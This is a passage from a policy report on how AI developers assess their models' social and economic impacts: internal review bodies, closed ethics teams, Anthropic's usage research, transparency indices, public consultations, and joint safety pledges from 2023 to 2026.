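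Google divides review work among several bodies. Of those described in Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has the clearest power, because it "approves model releases". Other reviewers assess the many applications that Google builds on its models. They are supposed to follow Google's AI Principles.

The forum meets after Google has trained the model. Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council can act earlier, because it evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the Principles. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the council's role as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems.

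Google has also set up an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. It considers the long-term opportunities, risks and impacts of developing AGI, including how to spread the benefits widely, which brings its remit closer to the subject of this dispute than that of any other internal body discussed here. But its role is to give "perspectives and recommendations". Google's councils on AGI itself are therefore advisory, while the forum that can say no reviews finished models. The directors on the Futures Council could take a concern to the full board, which can stop anything the company does, but they would be questioning a strategy they had already approved.

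Google has also twice moved staff who do this work. In 2024 it transferred its research division's Responsible AI teams to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it explained in *Building for our AI future*. Two years later it moved a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some inside the company feared the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Google's own reasoning from 2024 supports their concern. A department that has to persuade governments to trust Google's models also has little incentive to find fault with them, though policy staff arguably know more than engineers about elections and labour markets.

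Internal reviewers have sometimes blocked products or turned down clients. In 2021 Reuters interviewed the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. Google's cloud business had turned down a financial company that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system could repeat existing racial and gender bias. Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions, Microsoft had restricted software that imitates voices, and IBM had rejected a client's request for advanced facial recognition. In each case the reviewers were judging a particular use and could picture who would suffer from it, and refusing cost little compared with the business as a whole. A company's next general-purpose model is harder to refuse, because reviewers have no particular use from which to picture who would suffer, and blocking the model would cost a lot even relative to the whole business.

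### Meta's automated reviews

Much of what the public knows about Meta's product risk reviews comes from internal documents that NPR obtained in May 2025. For years, human reviewers had examined new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or dangerous content, and developers needed their approval before launch. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" that listed risks and the conditions the team had to meet.

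Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine "novel and complex issues". But according to the documents, the company was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, explaining that automated checks had taken over much of the manual work.

Automating reviews is defensible for routine changes, such as a small adjustment to a photo filter, and Microsoft also sorts its cases automatically. But it is hard to know which changes are small. A questionnaire can only cover problems somebody has already thought of, and the people answering it want to launch. A feature that made a chatbot slightly more affectionate might look routine on such a form, although it could affect millions of lonely users. The reviews also apply to products, while Meta's decisions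 about its most capable models fall under its frontier framework.

### Boards and teams that closed

Companies have tried more independent arrangements, and several ended badly. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of advanced technology. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met, and told Vox that it couldn't function as intended "in the current environment". Google had chosen the members itself, so employees and the public had no reason to accept them as representatives.

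DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when Google bought their company in 2014. Google agreed but never disclosed who sat on it. The founders later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, arguing that a single corporation should not control powerful AI. They wanted a legal right to autonomy rather than having to depend on Alphabet's goodwill. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks. DeepMind replied that it had explored various structures over the years and still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

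At Microsoft, a team called Ethics and Society helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. It had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the rest as part of 10,000 job cuts. Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and its central office. Platformer also obtained a recording of the 2022 reorganisation meeting. In it, a vice-president told the team that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Scott now co-leads the council that oversees responsible AI at Microsoft.

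OpenAI has closed two teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. AGI Readiness advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was moving the team's members to other groups. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He wanted to do policy research outside the industry, with more freedom to publish, and OpenAI said it supported his decision. The Mission Alignment team, set up in September 2024, promoted the company's goal, AGI that benefits all of humanity, to employees and the public. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its six or seven members. The company called this a routine reorganisation, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became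 its "chief futurist".

Some of these cases are more serious than others. Mission Alignment mostly explained OpenAI's purpose, so closing the team removed no check on the company's decisions. Microsoft's explanation is partly true, because its central reviews continued and grew. But managers could close all of these teams by reorganising the company. OpenAI can't abolish its Safety and Security Committee that way, because it has made commitments about the committee to two attorneys general.

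Reorganisations can damage ethics work even when nobody intends them to. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI ethics in technology companies. With each reorganisation, the interviewees lost colleagues and knowledge they relied on. They also had trouble getting attention in workplaces organised around product launches, and could seldom express their results in the numbers managers used to judge everyone else. Raising concerns put their careers at some risk.

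### A review that controlled the money

Better evidence that early review can work comes from Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020 with a large programme of grants for AI research. Applicants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read each statement and could send it back for more work, and applicants received no money until the panel was satisfied.

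In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) evaluated the panel's first year, when it considered 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered their survey, 58% felt the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. The survey was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and researchers might exaggerate the influence of a process run by their own university. Still, a review that changed even a third of projects before they began would be worth having.

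The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried a weaker version in the same year. It required authors to include a statement of their work's "broader impact", good and bad. Unlike at Stanford, authors wrote about impact after finishing the work, so the most they could change was the paper. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 of these statements. Some described specific consequences for privacy, jobs or the environment, while others were vague. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

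A company could copy Stanford's design quite closely, because it too controls a resource that projects need, the computing power to train a large model. Management could refuse to allocate computing power for any run above a certain size until a panel had accepted a statement of the run's likely effects on society. The review would then come before the training run, which is where Microsoft's 2022 Standard nominally placed it.

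How well such a review would work inside a company is much less certain. Stanford's panel didn't depend on the success of the projects it reviewed, whereas a company's reviewers are paid from the revenue of the products they would be delaying. The Stanford projects were also small and had stated aims, so researchers could easily change a dataset or consult another group. With a general-purpose model, the most useful change might be not to train it. Every researcher would willingly go through the Stanford process again, which suggests that the panel seldom asked for anything that drastic. The Stanford results are therefore good evidence that early review improves how people carry out a project, but little evidence about whether a company would let a review stop one.

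### China's legal requirement

China has made ethics review compulsory for some research. Its general rules date from 2023 and are available in English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up a committee of at least seven members, including specialists in the technology, specialists in ethics or law, and people from outside the organisation. The committee can approve a project, demand changes or reject it, and can later suspend or end it.

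At least five members must attend a normal review meeting, and any decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. When only five attend, a project needs four votes, so two members can prevent its approval.

Ten Chinese government departments added rules specifically for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *China*. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced them on 3 April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "trial guideline", but they are mandatory and took effect when the ministry issued them. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation. The rules apply to universities, companies and others whose AI research or development in China may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable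 development. They therefore cover any DeepSeek and Alibaba projects that meet that description.

A project's leader must submit its aims, funding, data, algorithms and expected uses, along with an assessment of its ethical risks and a plan for dealing with them. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. It considers, among other things, whether the research contributes to human well-being, whether its risks are reasonable given its benefits, and whether people could still control the system. An organisation without a suitable committee must use an outside review centre. Because the rules cover research and development, they can apply to a model before a company trains it, unlike Microsoft's pre-release reviews and Google's launch forum.

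Some projects also need a second review by experts whom the authorities appoint. This requirement covers systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at risk. It could easily apply to a powerful chatbot. But companies may skip the second review if the project already needs registration or approval under other rules, such as those for generative AI, and that procedure includes ethical requirements. The models with the most influence on society could therefore be reviewed only by their developer's own committee and through a government procedure designed for another purpose.

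The customer-support model would probably not be on the list. The developer's committee would decide, and it could count lost jobs among the risks, but the rules don't require it to. The company appoints and pays for the committee, though the rules require it to let the committee work independently. If the company breaks the rules, the authorities can impose penalties under existing laws on data, cybersecurity and scientific research. Call-centre workers can report a violation, but they have no vote and no right to see the assessment.

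The Chinese government also has its own idea of social harm. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* summarises the committees' task under the 2025 draft as confirming that a technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee that applied this strictly might reject a model because it helped people organise a protest, and critics of Western AI companies probably wouldn't consider that a success.

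Implementation is only beginning. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the ministry started a pilot programme in provinces that already host national AI innovation zones. Among other tasks, the programme is meant to help organisations set up committees, which the 2023 rules already required many of them to have. The committees must send annual reports to a government platform, so officials should be able to find out how often each one rejects a project. Those figures would be worth publishing, since no American company has released comparable ones.

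## Company research on social effects and consultation of the public

American companies publish far more about how people use their models than about the projects their reviewers turn down. Anthropic measures usage every few months. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind employ economists or social scientists, and several companies have asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave. An impact assessment would use the same kinds of evidence, but the evidence would have to be available before a company decides whether to build.

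### How Anthropic counts work

Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025 to track how people use its model, Claude. Anthropic (2026) explained in January that it has Claude classify anonymised transcripts by answering a fixed set of questions, such as whether the user wanted help with work, study or private life, how much freedom Claude had, and whether it succeeded. Anthropic also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and what people in them do. It then assigns each conversation to the occupation whose workers usually do the task.

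If someone asks Claude to draft a reply to a customer whose parcel never arrived, the closest matching task is handling complaints, so the conversation would count towards customer service representatives. But the user could be a shopkeeper rather than a support worker. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify the jobs of the people who make these requests.

The Index also separates automation from augmentation. A conversation counts as automated if the user hands over a task with little input ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections. The automated share describes a style of conversation, not the share of work that people have lost. For example, a lawyer who asks for a translation she would never have paid for adds to the automated share without displacing a translator.

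For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. One in ten thought they would probably lose their own job in that time. That is slightly below the normal US rate of job loss, but these respondents probably have steadier jobs than most. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%.

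Survey respondents who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security, but Anthropic can't rule out that enthusiasts delegate more. The survey also reached only people who still used Claude regularly, so it might well have missed someone like a support worker who stopped using it after losing her job to a chatbot. Roughly 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% of respondents were women.

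The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that an earlier edition found people get better results the longer they have used Claude, which could widen existing inequalities. This warning is useful, and a laboratory test would have missed it, but it required data from a million conversations with a model that was already on sale.

All of this measurement happens after models are released. The January edition described usage from November 2025, just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so a newer model was already on the market when the edition was published. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled one week in February, the week it released Opus 4.6. The company wants to understand economic effects "as early as possible" so that researchers and policymakers have time to prepare. The Index probably helps them, since usage data can show a change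 long before employment statistics do. But Anthropic has not publicly based a decision to train, delay or withhold a model on the Index.

### Scenarios for 2030

Some of Anthropic's research looks ahead. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house centre for studying AI's effects on society, published three scenarios for the American economy. The chart in Brown (2026), *How AI might reshape the economy*, puts output in January 2030 at $33.56 trillion without AI, $34.10 trillion if AI's effect is modest, $36.34 trillion if it is substantial and $44.44 trillion if it is extreme. Output in the extreme scenario is 32% higher than without AI, implying growth of about 9.4% a year instead of 2%.

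The range is too wide to settle much, but giving a narrower one would have been less honest. Readers can test their own assumptions in an interactive version, which Horsley (2026) described for NPR. The line without AI resembles the "no action" alternative in an environmental impact statement, but Anthropic uses it as a baseline for comparison, not as an option it might choose. The scenarios describe AI in general, so they don't show what the company's next model would add. The total covers only the United States, so it leaves out workers elsewhere, such as those in Manila's call centres.

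Anthropic has studied its own workforce too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior technical positions had become a smaller share of the company's hiring while its use of AI agents grew rapidly. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Hiring managers increasingly wanted autonomy and judgment, and cared less about technical expertise. This fits the American payroll data in which young workers in exposed occupations fell behind, though one fast-growing AI company is hardly typical. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an awkward finding about itself, although the study also serves as advertising, since it reports how much more code and how many more sales each employee now produces.

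Anthropic has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on workers, according to ABC News's *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, the company takes in that much revenue in a little over a day. By October, Anthropic was saying in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that "bolder approaches may be needed," and it suggested direct payments to particular groups as one possible use of its public benefit fund.

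Another team's research has a clearer effect on decisions. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a group that studies how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, and uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour, create new evaluations and improve products. If the team found that Claude made lonely users more dependent on it, the company could retrain the model to respond differently. Retraining couldn't fix unemployment, because a customer support model that puts people out of work is doing what its buyers want.

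### Research at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has at times studied a model's potential effect on jobs before releasing it. In March 2023, three days after GPT-4 launched, OpenAI researchers and a colleague from the University of Pennsylvania published *GPTs are GPTs*. They estimated that around 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. They had used GPT-4 to help classify the tasks, so the work must have begun before the public could use the model. But the study estimated which tasks a model could speed up, not job losses, and OpenAI did not present it as a condition of the launch.

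OpenAI's best-known later effort is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts compared a model's result with a human's without knowing which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models were improving roughly linearly and that the best were approaching the quality of industry experts' work.

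A company can run GDPval before it releases a model, or even during training, so the benchmark could supply part of a prior assessment. However, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that a model could take over a whole job. In customer service, one of the occupations covered, a benchmark task comes with its instructions and files, but a real caller may not know what is wrong with her router, or may be too angry to describe it.

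Even a perfect measure of ability would leave out demand, which the Philippine figures depended on heavily. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents the benchmark as a way to communicate how models can help people. OpenAI also used it to market GPT-5.2 at the model's launch in December 2025, advertising that the model beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. A labour economist might see the same number as a reason to study more closely what would happen to those professionals.

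Microsoft researchers used a method close to Anthropic's. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to O*NET activities and scored each occupation by how well AI could help with it. Customer service representatives, who number nearly 2.9 million in the United States, were among the 40 highest-scoring occupations. The researchers warned against reading the scores as forecasts of job losses. The conversations were from 2024, so this study was also done after the chatbot's release.

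Google DeepMind has done more of its thinking in advance. In December 2021, Weidinger and colleagues published a list of 21 risks from language models, including lost jobs and unequal access as well as discrimination and misinformation. It appeared alongside DeepMind's account of Gopher, a large model the company never opened to the public. In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues examined what would happen if millions of people had AI assistants acting for them, when few such products existed. Both are good examples of anticipation in Stilgoe and colleagues' sense. It's much harder to credit them with responsiveness, because neither led to an announced decision to drop or postpone a model.

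### How much the companies report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, checked how often developers report such evidence when they release a model. They collected 186 release reports and 248 later sources, mostly papers and leaderboards by outsiders, and interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. They scored each release report on seven kinds of impact, giving 0 for no mention of an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

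The table combines their quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models. The figures for 2025 run to the third quarter.

| Kind of impact | All 186 models | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.23 |
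| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The average release therefore falls short of even a vague mention of each subject, and reporting in 2025 was half as detailed as in 2022. Some of the decline could come from new developers who report little, since the sample has 17 models from 2022 and 47 from 2025. But individual companies' reporting also got worse. Meta described its tests for bias well for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting improved from the second to the third quarter of 2025, but one quarter with 11 models is weak evidence of a recovery.

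Environmental reporting collapsed even though companies had already shown that they could do it. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". That would also explain why reporting is best on sensitive content, since a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses the company that sells it.

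Outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64 on average, against 0.77 for the developers' own. This comparison favors the outsiders, because Reuel and colleagues found the outsiders' papers by searching for each kind of impact, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its tests for bias in detail. Outsiders can test a public model for stereotypes, but they can't supply everything that companies leave out, such as how much electricity the model's training used or what the company paid its moderators.

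The study also leaves out jobs, inequality and the concentration of power. Reuel and colleagues covered only what a developer can evaluate without knowing how people will use the model. This is a sensible way to compare 186 reports, but a company could score 3 on everything without considering how its model might affect call-centre workers.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) has a wider scope and scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average total fell from 58 the year before to 41. On average, companies met only 29% of the indicators on impact after release and only 25% of those on usage data. Anthropic and Google each met two of the seven impact indicators, OpenAI and Meta each met one, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI met none. Anthropic met three of the five usage data indicators, and OpenAI met one.

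The public would not learn much about harm from a higher impact score. Most of the seven indicators cover who uses the model and through which products, and the only assessment they require is of the *benefits* of deployment. A developer could therefore meet all seven without saying anything about lost jobs.

Part of the fall in the total score also reflects stricter indicators, 55 of which were new. But companies also cooperated less: 30% of those invited agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and Microsoft was among those that declined, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Before the criteria changed, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) had already found that most developers were secretive about impact in both earlier editions of the index.

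### Who decides what gets published

Companies that study their effects on society can choose which results to release. In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects, and that this had contributed to the decision of at least two members of its economic research team to leave. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the information the company had become guarded about included data on jobs that AI might replace.

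One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. After he left, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions to problems with AI as well as identify them, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*.

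OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope, and that its economists still published rigorous analysis. The reply has some merit. The month Cunningham left, he and his colleagues published *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of 1.5 million conversations and one of the most detailed accounts of chatbot use by any company. But the complaint was about research on subjects that are uncomfortable for OpenAI, and usage is not one of them. The complaint is also hard for outsiders to check, because a suppressed report might leak, but there is nothing to leak if an economist never starts a study because she expects her managers to block it.

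Kwon's memo is reasonable advice for a company but not for an impact assessment. If economists have to bring a solution whenever they report a problem, they will report problems without solutions late or not at all, and those are the problems the public most needs to hear about before a launch.

The team had been part of AGI Readiness until a year earlier, when OpenAI closed that group and moved the economists under its new chief economist (Fortune, 2024). Their new boss was more senior, but their work was no longer connected to the question of readiness.

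Outside researchers could check a company's findings if they had the same data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold the real-world data, and that their published analyses often answer questions the laboratories chose themselves. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed studies of Claude's users, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups did their own analysis. This is an improvement because outsiders chose the questions. But Anthropic still controls access to the data, and an economist studying displaced workers would not find them in Claude's conversations.

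### Asking the public

Companies have also consulted people outside the industry, and more seriously than critics sometimes allow. These are the main exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI (2023) | Ten teams with grants of $100,000 each, which recruited their own participants | Ways to let the public decide how AI should behave |
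| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot |
| Meta, Community Forum (2023) | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should give advice and treat users |
| Meta, Community Forum (2024) | About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should personalise what they do |
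| OpenAI, collective alignment (2025) | Over 1,000 people in several countries | Which of several answers a model should give |

Anthropic's exercise had the most traceable result. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it invited a broadly representative group of Americans to vote on proposed rules and add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with wide support into a "constitution", a list of principles it uses to train a model, and compared it with the constitution its staff had written. The two overlapped by about half. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

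The researchers then trained one small model on each list. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. This suggests that ordinary people can write workable rules for an AI system. Anthropic still kept its own constitution for the models it sold, but added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, when it released Claude 3 in 2024.

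OpenAI's grants mainly produced methods rather than rules. Nearly 1,000 teams applied for the ten awards. One winner, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to people with personal dilemmas, such as a girl considering an abortion, and looked for values that supporters of different parties could agree on. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments would not bind it, at least for the time being. It later set up a small team to continue the work.

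That work eventually led to changes in OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In 2025 the company asked people to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and give their reasons, and compared their preferences with the Spec. Participants mostly agreed with the existing rules. Where they didn't, OpenAI's staff drafted amendments, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others.

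Meta used the most careful method. With Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, it gave participants balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and surveyed them before and after. This is a better guide to considered opinion than an ordinary poll, because people often answer polls about subjects they have barely thought about. In 2023, most participants found it acceptable for a chatbot to behave like a human or remember past conversations, as long as it told users it was doing so. Meta treated the results as input for its products and did not commit in advance to following them.

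All five exercises were about how an AI system should behave, and none covered whether anyone should build AGI. A participant who thought that nobody should train a more powerful chatbot could at most have suggested changes to how the existing one behaved.

Anthropic came somewhat closer to consulting the public in December 2025, when it interviewed nearly 81,000 people about their hopes and fears for AI. All of them used Claude, so the interviews missed people who avoid chatbots on principle and workers who don't use Claude but whose employers bought a chatbot to replace them. The June survey for the Economic Index asked respondents to "dream big" about "an economy shaped by AI" in ten years, which left little room for anyone who hoped AI would not shape the economy. About a third hoped for widely shared gains.

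Majorities in outside polls have favoured pausing development. Participants in Meta's forums have time to learn about the subject and hear both sides, which addresses the objection companies could raise that a poll is too crude for such a complicated decision.

Governments have used similar methods to decide whether to build something. In 2017 South Korea suspended work on two partly built nuclear reactors for about three months while 471 citizens studied the case for and against. They knew the country had already spent a great deal on the reactors and would lose most of it by stopping. Of the citizens, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors, and the government resumed construction.

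## Joint pledges, outside checks and the record of compliance

South Korea let a group of citizens help make the decision, but governments dealing with AI developers have mostly settled for promises. Since 2023 the leading companies have joined in four main sets of promises, two at the White House, one in Seoul and one at Buckingham Palace. A joint promise addresses one of the developers' main objections, that they would have to hold back alone, because competitors take on the same duties at the same time. It's also harder to drop quietly than a company's own policy, because one company can't rewrite a text that a dozen others have signed.

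### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple joined in the summer of 2024.

The companies promised to attack their models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), with outside help, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and pictures, publish what their models can and can't do, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

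Three of the eight commitments, those on testing, public reporting and research, mention societal risks. This makes the pledge nominally broader than any frontier safety framework, but its examples are mostly bias, discrimination and privacy. Only the last commitment deals with work. In it, the companies agree to support training that helps workers "prosper from the benefits of AI", but they are not required to estimate how many workers would need it.

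The commitments covered only models more powerful than those on the market in mid-2023, a group that now includes every flagship model. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on much the same subjects came into force. In early 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, Anthropic removed its page about the commitments from its website. A watchdog group noticed, and Anthropic said it still stood by them. Pledges like this get little enforcement beyond this kind of public scrutiny. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, but it would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "prioritize" a kind of research.

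### Seoul and the promise not to build

In May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among them.

Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company would assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and would set thresholds above which a severe risk was intolerable. If it couldn't keep the risk below its threshold, "in the extreme" it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

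The Seoul commitment is the only joint pledge that contains a promise not to build, but each company sets its own threshold and so can loosen the promise by editing its own framework. The commitment makes no exception for what competitors do, but several companies have since added one to their frameworks. Anthropic now promises to pause only if it is ahead of its competitors and the danger is material. A strict reader would call that a breach of what Anthropic signed in Seoul. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul promise applies only "in the extreme" and lets each company define the extreme, and nobody has the authority to decide which reading is right.

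Social impact is mostly absent. The thresholds concern severe risks, and research on societal risks appears only in an accompanying list of good practices, much as it did in the White House text. Companies also have to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in their risk assessments, so a company can comply by disclosing that it consults none of them.

### The accord of September 2026

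On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new pledge. Anthropic calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed an earlier pledge in 2023, are not among the signatories.

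According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord has four points. Companies will adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and will give the staff in charge enough power to stop models from breaking into other systems. They will bring in outside evaluators. An independent board committee will review reports on how well the controls work.

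In early December the White House's AI task force added deadlines. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* explains that companies have until 31 December 2026 to set up safety teams and find outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to establish the internal controls and the review committees. Anthropic and OpenAI have little to change, since they have had safety teams for years and already have board committees that deal with safety. xAI has more to do, as the reviewers of a safety index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there as recently as June.

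Nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline. Trump described the agreement as "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was a start and not the only thing they would ever do.

The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments but much narrower. A journalist can check on 1 January whether each company has named an evaluator, which nobody could do with a promise to prioritise research. The accord's four points deal with dangerous abilities and misbehaving models, and none covers work, inequality or democracy. It came two months after the Hugging Face incident became public and reads like a response to it.

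### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest text is a set of ten principles for AI that the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, published at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December 2026. They came out of a meeting King Charles held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The principles call for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). They also call for opportunities in work and education, care for the environment, "prudence at the frontier" and fair sharing of AI's "benefits and burdens", according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

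The word "burdens" is important because the earlier pledges either promised benefits or listed dangers, while this one acknowledges that AI will cause hardship that somebody has to bear. A company that replaced 200,000 support workers and gave them no help would have trouble calling that fair.

It is less clear who has promised anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation uses the word "participants" and quotes George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, as welcoming the principles, but welcoming them does not commit OpenAI to follow them. The foundation says it doesn't aim to prescribe a regulatory system and hopes the principles will help people ask the right questions. The principles would be quite useful as a list of questions for an impact assessment, but no company has agreed to write one.

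### Evaluators at Anthropic

Two of the companies had already offered more than the accord's requirement for outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outsiders in the company. They would have ongoing access like an employee's, verify that Anthropic was keeping its promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

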